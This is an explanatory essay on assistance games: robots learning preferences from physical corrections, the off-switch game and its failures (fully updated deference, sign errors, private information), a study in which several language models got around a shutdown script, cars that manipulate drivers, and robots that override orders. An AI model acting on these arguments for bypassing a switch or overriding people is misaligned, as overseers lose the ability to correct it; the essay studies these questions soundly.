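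All the reward functions in these tests were simple weighted sums, and the simulated designer's mistakes were random. A real designer may overlook the same kind of thing every time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot treats each one as a separate observation of what she wants and combines them. She no longer has to find one reward function that works everywhere, but she still has to come up with the environments.

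### Teaching a robot arm by pushing it

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under the most common method, impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a push is useful information about how the robot should do its task, because people rarely bother to push a robot that is doing what they want.

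A full calculation of the best response would be too slow for a moving arm. The robot therefore keeps a single best estimate of the person's reward function and adjusts it after each push. It bends its planned path as described above and compares the two paths:

new weight = old weight − α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the cup's height above the table. Its weight is how heavily the robot penalizes it, and α sets how much one push can change that weight. Suppose the planned path scores 0.8 for height, a push lowers this to 0.6, and α is 0.5. The weight on height then rises by 0.1. The robot plans a new path with the new weight, so it carries the cup lower for the rest of the journey, even where nobody pushes it.

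*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes two trials of this method. In the first, ten people from the Berkeley campus corrected a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high in another and moved it over a laptop in a third. Each person did every task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm under ordinary impedance control.

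People pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time, and it came closer to the desired path. All three differences were highly significant. On a seven-point scale, participants gave it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm. But they did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant thought a hard enough push sometimes made the arm switch into another mode.

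The impedance-controlled arm couldn't learn at all, so it was bound to score badly for understanding. The trial shows that learning from pushes beats ignoring them, which is a low bar, though most such arms do ignore them. Losey and colleagues also ran a harder comparison in simulation, against an arm that changed its path when pushed but didn't change its estimate of what the person wanted. The learning arm needed less effort from the simulated person than that arm did, too.

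Someone who pushes the arm to lower the cup may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from everything in the push will infer that she wanted the tilt. In the second trial, twelve people compared an arm that updated all its weights after every push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, the arm that changed one weight at a time learned a better estimate of the reward function. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the right height less well. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. However, they did not push less, and the paths the two arms followed were about equally good overall.

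Learning one thing at a time assumes that each push has one purpose. This model of a person is crude, but it accounts for a kind of mistake that the noisily rational formula leaves out. In one simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull the arm towards her own body as well. She had to correct the arm during an average of 5.2 time steps when it learned from everything and 3.6 when it learned one thing at a time.

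### Pushes that fit nothing the robot knows

With all of these methods, the robot picks the candidate reward function that fits best. If the right one isn't among the candidates, the robot will settle on a wrong one, however carefully it tracks its uncertainty. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to detect this. The robot infers the reward function and the noise level in the person's behavior together, instead of using a noise level fixed in advance. If the person's actions look almost random under every candidate, she probably wants something that none of the candidates captures.

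Suppose the robot has two candidates, A and B, for what a person wants, and she can choose among three paths. The paths are worth −2, 0 and −4 under A, and −4, −2 and 0 under B. She takes the first path, which isn't the best one under either candidate.

| Noise level | P(first path) if she wants A | P(first path) if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| β = 10 | 32.9% | 26.9% |

A robot that starts with even odds between A and B and assumes a noise level of 1 becomes 88% sure that she wants A, only because B fits even worse. A robot that also gives even odds to noise levels of 1 and 10 becomes 82% sure that the level is 10, and its belief in A rises only to 61%. Bobu and colleagues call the inverse of the noise level situational confidence. When this confidence is low for every candidate, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore what the person did and carry on.

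They tried this with twelve people, who guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 reward functions, which differed in the weight they gave to efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right answer with high confidence. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in all 19 candidates, because it had no feature for distance from the body.

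The method failed when a wrong explanation happened to fit. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting themselves from the coffee also kept it well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The robot could also lose confidence when the right explanation was among those it was considering. Its formula rated lowering the cup at once and moving it just above the surface as the best way to keep it close to the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as a mistake, so it needed all twelve demonstrations to work out what they were doing.

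For pushes, the robot needs a faster test, so it looks at wasted effort. If height is the only feature it knows about, and someone pushes the arm mostly sideways and slightly down, she could have achieved the same change in height with a much smaller push. The estimated noise level is proportional to

(strength of her push)² − (strength of the smallest push with the same effect)²

The larger this difference, the less the robot learns from the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this reduction using pushes from twelve other people.

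They then ran a trial with twelve participants, who corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. When the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, the new method did about as well as one with a fixed noise level. When it lacked that feature, the new method kept the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes.

When the robot in that trial lacked the feature, it avoided learning something false but still didn't learn what people wanted. An assistant that disregards instructions it can't explain may be safer than one that misreads them, but the person still doesn't get what she asked for, and she may not know why. Stopping to ask would address that, but the trial didn't test it. Giving the robot more reward functions to consider doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it makes a wrong one more likely to fit a few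 pushes well. The robot then needs more evidence, and more varied evidence, to find out that none of them is right. The method also can't distinguish low confidence caused by lacking the right reward function from low confidence caused by having the right one but a poor model of how people make mistakes.

In all three trials of corrections, the experimenters decided what the participants were supposed to want. They had no direct access to anyone's real preferences, so they showed people the path that the arm should follow and asked them to teach it. This gave them a correct answer to score the robot against, but it left out much of what makes preferences hard to learn. Participants had no reason to change their minds halfway through, or to want two things that conflicted. In the first trial, each journey lasted 15 seconds. The robots had only a few features to consider, all easy for a person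 to understand, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a robot can quickly work out which of a few known features someone is correcting. They don't show that it could learn how a household wants its kitchen run, or that people would still be satisfied with it after a month.

### Cars that plan around other drivers

A self-driving car shares the road with people it doesn't work for, and it can pursue its own goals using a model of what those people want. In 2016, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues published a planning method that predicts how a human driver will respond to each thing the car might do. At a junction, their car backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed this as a signal; the planner found it by searching for actions that would lead to the desired response.

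This is inverse reinforcement learning without the shared goal of an assistance game. The car estimates the driver's reward function to predict what she will do, then maximises its own. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the idea to traffic, using autonomous cars to influence the drivers around them so that the road can carry more vehicles. The paper acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the human driver. The calculation that leads a car to back up and let someone go first, which seems considerate, could also lead it to cut in front of a driver because it predicts that she will brake.

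*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars were becoming more aggressive as their designers adopted such methods. This matters more because human drivers are not perfectly rational, so a car that relies on a driver to give way may be wrong. The paper proposes making courtesy to other drivers part of what the car optimises. In recordings of real traffic, it finds that courtesy helps explain how people drive, so a car that models other drivers as purely selfish will misread some of what they do.

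## When a robot lets itself be switched off

A self-driving car can plan around other drivers by predicting how they will react, and a more capable machine could plan around the person who holds its off switch. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do this, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the machine is running. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by altering the machine's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this produces, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* they looked for a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

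### Three moves

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot only has a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or getting around her in any other way. It can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her answer, or it can switch itself off, which counts as 0. Both players receive the same payoff, as in every assistance game:

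| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets the robot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so leaving the decision to her yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

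The same reasoning works for any belief about U. A perfect judge turns every negative value into 0 and leaves the positive ones alone, so a robot that waits gets the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move. With a perfect judge,

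Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. Δ is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is nearly certain which.

They compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's answer tells the robot whether U is positive, which is all the robot needs to know about U. But her answer has to depend on U. If a faulty switch cut the power 30% of the time regardless of what the robot proposed, waiting would be worth only 70% of 4, or 2.8, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

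### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the human err at rate e, so that she stops a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with probability e. Waiting then yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, which simplifies to 8 − 12e. This beats the 4 from acting at once only if e is below one third. The limit depends on the robot's belief:

| What the robot believes about the action | Acting at once | Waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
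|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.8, −20 with 0.2 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −20 with 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −500 with 0.01 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9e | 34% |

As the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes from the person judging it. Even a small chance of disaster makes it more tolerant again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely certain robot has reason to wait only for someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error, in which random noise distorts the human's sense of what each option is worth. In that model, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

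A noisily rational person errs less often when more is at stake. With the odds in the first row and a noise level of 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12%. Waiting yields 5.4, so the robot waits. At a noise level of 20, her error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and waiting yields only 3.9, so the robot acts at once.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive to wait into two parts:

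Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures its uncertainty. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, or how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is a correction, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess by pressing the switch when μ is positive or letting the robot proceed when μ is negative.

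The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections came at random. The other term, σ²E[π′], is what it gains because her corrections depend on U. That gain is small if she decides almost at random or gives the same answer whatever the action is worth. The table works through an example in which the robot's average estimate is 4 and the human's noise level is 4.

| Robot's uncertainty σ | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ | Δ if she never erred |
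|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.25 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.21 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.12 | −0.93 | 0.02 |

Halving the uncertainty σ from 8 to 4 removes about two thirds of the gain from her judgement but hardly changes the loss from her interference, so the robot stops waiting. A robot facing a perfect judge would still wait, though it would gain very little by doing so once σ fell to 2.

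Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think that a robot should always wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They argue that giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of it. Even if something were wrong with the car's driving, a toddler could hardly recognise the problem or respond to it properly. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. However, the formula contains only the car's estimate of how often its passenger errs, so an adult whom the car wrongly rated as a poor judge would lose the switch too.

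### How uncertain the designer should make it

A designer can make a robot more willing to wait for a human's decision by making it more uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who knows the range of preferences among customers and whose robot gets a noisy reading of each customer's own. If the robot treats the reading as noisier than it is, it waits more readily but gets worse at picking something worth proposing, and a human who can only say yes or no can't make up for that. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. With more actions to choose from, the designer had to give up more value for the same willingness to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

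The basic game also assumes that asking the human loses nothing. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined that assumption along with two others, that the game is played once and that the human is rational. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that is not corrigible, meaning it does not let people correct it or shut it down. In the second row of the table of error rates, the robot gains only 0.2 by waiting for a perfect judge, so it will go ahead if interrupting her loses more than that. In the third row, where the action might be worth −500, waiting gains 5, so the robot will wait unless the interruption loses more than 5. A robot that counts these losses skips some questions but still asks when it sees a chance of disaster. Freedman and Gleave suggest that near-corrigible behaviour may protect people from the most catastrophic outcomes, and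 that it may make more sense to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree.

### Once the robot has learned enough

The robot also learns from every answer the human gives. If it moves from 80% to 99% confidence that actions of a certain kind are good, the rate of human error it tolerates falls from 33% to 2%, and at 99.9% confidence to 0.2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that uncertainty therefore can't provide lasting control over a very capable machine. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

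Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a reference website about AI alignment, describes a machine with three candidates for the right utility function. The machine has begun acting on the first when its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first is wrong and gives each of the others a 50% probability. Suppose its best compromise between those two would score 50 whichever is right, while the programmers, who know which is right, would score 70 if the machine shut down and left the work to them. Shutting down is then the better choice.

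But the machine may also be able to prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then act on that candidate more skilfully than they could, scoring perhaps 95. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist the button while it is still uncertain.

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in the conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, a robot that could find out U with certainty on its own would earn 8 on average. Waiting earns 8 − 12e, so any chance of human error would make disabling the switch the better choice.

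Arbital explains why giving the machine doubts that it cannot resolve by watching people would not keep it deferential. The machine has a reason to accept shutdown only if it believes that what people do depends on which candidate set of preferences is right. But then it can learn from what they do without letting them shut it down. Uncertainty that no observation could reduce does not affect its behaviour, because the machine just acts on the average of the remaining candidates. Russell's advice to give every possible preference some probability keeps the machine from ruling out the truth, but does not by itself keep it deferential.

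The obvious reply is that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, because it no longer makes the mistakes about preferences that the switch was meant to protect against. Arbital agrees that if anyone could specify starting beliefs that reliably led a machine to the right values, they could let it learn at any speed. But according to Arbital, every formal proposal for such beliefs by 2017 had quickly run into objections. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, illustrates the danger with an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences. It plans to cover the universe in paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

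The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how likely the machine is to learn what people really want. The objection also assumes a machine that can both prevent its own shutdown and learn a great deal without people's cooperation, so it has little force against a household robot that learns mainly from its owner's answers. Arbital suggests that a machine would need to believe that its reasoning about values will come out wrong even after it has allowed for that possibility, but nobody there claims to know how to build such a belief.

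### A sign error in the reward function

An ordinary programming mistake can have the same effect much sooner. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky route is worth 2 or 54.

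The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human says. Her instructions can change only its belief about θ, and because of its sign error it prefers the risky route at either value. A shutdown button partway along the route doesn't help, because the robot has no more reason to obey a shutdown order than any other. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so she loses on average however she plays.

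The result that waiting never hurts depends on the robot considering the correct range of possibilities. This robot is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but only about θ, and it is certain about the sign.

Carey then tried to repair the robot. If the designers hard-code it to obey the button, the human can order the safe route and press the button whenever the robot takes the risky one, and she averages 0.9. But if the robot can find a path around the button, the loss returns, because the robot will take that path to avoid having to obey. Giving it a large reward for shutting down achieves nothing, because a robot without the fault would shut down as well. The designers could instead give it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. That works as long as avoiding the button reduces its reward. If avoiding the button slightly increases its reward, for instance because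 it can reuse the button's parts, it will avoid the button.

One answer is to give the robot a much broader set of hypotheses, including hypotheses about its own programming. Carey replies that no computer could reason over every possible world and value function, so real designers will use approximations, which may also contain errors. A simpler safeguard may be to make the robot stop whenever an order is highly improbable under all of its hypotheses. In the example, the robot assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, so her shutdown order is highly improbable under both of its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to detect when a push on a robot arm fitted none of the robot's hypotheses. However, the program that detects the mismatch would also have to be free of errors.

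Carey proposed a small shutdown module that overrides everything else in the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thought such a design could fit within assistance games but did not provide one. Carey's games show that the off-switch theorem gives no protection when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is when people would most want a switch. They do not show how common such mistakes are.

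### A robot that knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and kept a perfectly rational human who shares the robot's goal. In their example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant doesn't know that, but it can see whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

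| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant waits, and she again agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can do, so the ideal assistant bypasses her half the time.

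Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. But telling the human more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, an ideal assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit. When she can see the whole version number, it runs one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control.

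Communication solves the problem in the two-version game. If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, she can decide correctly in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that it is always safe for the assistant to wait if it can send unlimited messages. But they also construct games with limited communication in which allowing one more possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

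Garber and colleagues argue that these assistants' behaviour could still be a problem even though they all maximise the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out something she cares about, such as approving any deletion herself. They also say they don't know whether the games behind their more surprising results resemble common situations. *Human Control* (2023) lists demanding conditions under which an assistance-game robot does shut down when it should. For instance, the robot must know what the human has observed, and she must never ask for a shutdown she doesn't need.

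### Listening without deferring

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examined the comparison with the value of information. The theorem behind it, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer might not want such an agent. Many people give extra weight to the worst case, and an assistant that did the same could refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also so hard to compute that real systems can only approximate it. Neth argues that if a robot gives any probability to updating wrongly, it will do best to refuse free information in some situations.

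Neth's other argument accepts all of Good's assumptions. It adapts Russell's example of an AI assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

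The assistant would still be willing to hear her answer. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, asking her and doing as she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then making its own decision is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. Information has value to the assistant only as long as the assistant is free to ignore it. A working off switch takes away that freedom, so a robot that values information may not value the switch.

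In the hotel example the assistant ignores Alice over a difference of less than half a point, and it would wait if it saw a substantial risk of harming her. Neth grants that not asking therefore looks reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers adopted the off-switch game because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine that is quite sure people will accept a permanently orange sky as a side effect of stopping climate change. If the machine is wrong, a single failure to ask can't be undone. Neth concludes that a guarantee of safety needs strong assumptions about the robot, which may not fit real machines, because weaker assumptions that fit more machines guarantee little.

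### Putting deference first

Some recent replies no longer rely on uncertainty alone to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including the version with private information. The paper also extends the game to many steps, in which the agent must not disable, hide or press the switch, and any agents it creates must follow the same rules.

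Such an agent should keep deferring even after it has learned everything it can, unlike the fully updated machine. But it also defers when the human's judgement is poor. In the first example, waiting for a person who decides by tossing a coin yields 2, while acting at once yields 4. A car with these priorities would obey the toddler's order to stop unless its designers had specified whose orders count. The designers would also have to program the deference itself without mistakes, so Carey's worry about errors still applies to that part of the system.

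*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game and treats a shutdown command as an extra message the human sends along with her preferences. "Non-Archimedean" utilities let one consideration outrank another no matter how much of each is at stake, much as deference outranks the task in Nayebi's design. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) still relies on uncertainty, and works out when that uncertainty keeps two interacting agents corrigible.

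Other work studies when a machine should consult people at all. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and the original off-switch game is the special case in which the human always steps in when asked. The AI learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low, so its designers don't have to make it uncertain about the human's reward function. But the rewards have to reflect the risk, and they may not reflect a disaster that has never happened. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both the human and the AI private information and penalizes both asking and overseeing. In its version of the off-switch game, the AI can distinguish two situations and does best to ask in only one of them. If it asked in both, the human couldn't infer from the question which situation they were in,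 and she would have to choose her correction without knowing. Selective waiting is useful in the file-deletion game for the same reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether the shutdown problem justifies these remedies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that solutions impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that existing arguments do not establish that machines would resist shutdown when doing so would be catastrophic. Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen of them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. These models were not assistance-game robots, so the test can't show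 whether uncertainty about preferences would have changed their behaviour.

Instructing the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5, 2% in o3 and 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad points out that the models were not doing anything dangerous, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind added an explanation of how the models should shut themselves down, and resistance disappeared in all three models they tested.

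## When a robot should depart from an order

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes something and the human decides. In everyday use, the person usually gives an order first and the robot decides whether to obey. Milli and colleagues say a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

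Software has departed from literal instructions for decades, and people have often welcomed it. "Do What I Mean" packages, which date from around 1970, corrected programmers' errors by inferring what they had intended. Milli and colleagues asked how much a person gains, and how much obedience she gives up, when a robot treats all her orders this way.

### Orders as evidence

In Milli and colleagues' supervision model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot sees the order and then chooses which action to carry out. As in an assistance game, only the person knows θ, which here stands for the weights in the reward function. She sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot learns about θ from her orders. To keep the mathematics manageable, they mostly study a version in which each step offers a new set of actions that doesn't depend on what the robot did before.

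They measure two things:

- obedience: the probability that the robot does what she ordered
- autonomy advantage, Δ: the average reward of the robot's action minus the average reward of the action she ordered

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot can therefore have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

Suppose a car's passenger prefers either comfort or speed. The car initially considers the two equally likely, and it assumes that she gives the wrong order on 20% of trips. An order for comfort is then four times as likely from someone who prefers comfort (80%) as from someone who prefers speed (20%), so each one multiplies the odds for comfort by four. After five such orders the odds are 1,024 to 1. On the sixth trip she orders speed, which divides the odds by four and leaves them at 256 to 1. The car concludes that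 she has made a mistake and drives gently.

If the car's assumptions are correct, this decision is right 256 times out of 257. The car would override her as early as the third trip, because two orders for comfort followed by one for speed leave odds of 4 to 1 that she prefers comfort. By that trip, it gives passengers what they want 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for an obedient car. If a trip in the right style is worth 1 and any other trip 0, the autonomy advantage is about 0.10.

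### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Milli and colleagues first prove that the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage. This robot averages θ over its posterior belief and picks the action with the highest reward under that average. It can always choose to follow the order, so its choice can't be worse on average than obeying.

They also prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each order rules out every θ under which a different action would have been better. The ordered action is then the best one under every θ that remains, so it is also best on average. If she sometimes errs, a robot whose starting belief hasn't ruled out the truth will eventually know θ well enough to recognise some of her mistakes. It can then do better than she does, so always obeying can't be its best policy.

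In the long run, a robot can use any method of estimating θ, even one that isn't ideal, as long as it settles on the true value. Once the robot knows θ, it picks the best action every time. It therefore follows the person's orders only when they are right, and avoids all the losses her mistakes would have caused. In the passenger example, the autonomy advantage rises to 0.20 and obedience falls to 80%.

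A person who makes more mistakes has more to gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys, but her orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants. If the passenger gives the wrong order 40% of the time, each order for comfort multiplies the odds that she wants comfort by only 1.5.

| Trip | Δ if she errs 20% of the time | Δ if she errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
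| 5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| In the long run | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with noise levels of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and up to 500 orders. When the simulated person was noisier, the autonomy advantage eventually rose higher but took longer to reach that level.

### The first order

These results are averages over everyone the robot might serve and can hide a group that does badly. Suppose 90% of passengers prefer comfort, and the car knows this. When a new passenger orders speed, the odds that she prefers comfort fall from 9:1 to 9:4. Comfort is still more likely, so the car overrides her first order. On first trips, the car gives 90% of passengers what they want, compared with 80% for an obedient car, but it never gives speed to the 10% who prefer it.

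A robot can avoid this by using maximum-likelihood estimation, which ignores the starting belief and picks the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. After a single order for speed, the estimate favours speed, so the car obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best action. Their proof caps the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always fit a single order slightly better. If any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow the first order, this one will too. A robot that averages over its posterior belief, or uses the single most probable θ, might not follow the first order, because its starting belief can outweigh that order.

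Another advantage of maximum-likelihood estimation is that the robot takes the same actions even if its designer has misjudged how noisy the person is. The noisily rational formula always divides θ by β, so doubling β also doubles the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. By contrast, the car that starts with a 90% belief in comfort overrides a first order for speed if it assumes a 20% error rate, but obeys if it assumes 5%. Maximum-likelihood estimation protects only against misjudging the amount of noise, however, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not truly noisily rational.

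In the main simulations, the robot used maximum-likelihood estimation and chose among 10 actions, each described by 10 features. The weights and features were drawn at random from bell curves centred on zero, and β was set to 2. With these settings, the best action is worth about 4.7 on average, and an action picked at random is worth 0. Over 100 orders, the robot's autonomy advantage rose towards its maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed few orders other than the right ones.

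### When the passenger is ill

Suppose the passenger orders speed on the sixth trip because she has fallen ill and needs to get to a hospital. The car's model does not account for illness. Its odds of 256 to 1 compare only two hypotheses, that she generally prefers comfort and that she generally prefers speed, so it drives gently even though she needs to arrive quickly.

Repeating the order hardly helps. The car treats each order as a separate possible mistake, so she would have to ask for speed four more times to bring the odds back to even. The car is harder to correct the longer she has been consistent, and after twenty quiet trips she would have to ask nineteen more times. The model also assumes that her orders depend only on the situation and her preferences, so she never reacts to being ignored.

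Milli and colleagues tested robots that had the wrong features, giving them between 1 and 20 when 10 mattered. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct ones, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

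Missing features cause disobedience, most clearly when a robot considers only one feature. Such a robot can conclude only that more of the feature is better or that less of it is better. Out of ten actions, only the one with the most and the one with the least can seem best to it, so it will override an order for any of the other eight, however good the person's reason. Extra features make a robot more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order as correct.

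The same fact provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, which was ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If its features are adequate, the two actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot obeys permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

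The test can detect only large gaps in the robot's set of features. With ten actions and nine randomly drawn features, every action is still the best one for some set of weights, so a robot that lacks one feature out of ten will pass every time. The missing feature makes little difference in the simulations, where a robot that knew the other nine weights exactly would earn about 4.5 per order instead of 4.7. But all the weights there came from the same bell curve, so one feature was unlikely to matter far more than the rest. In the car example, illness matters far more than comfort, yet the car would also pass the test, because each of its two hypotheses makes one of the two orders correct.

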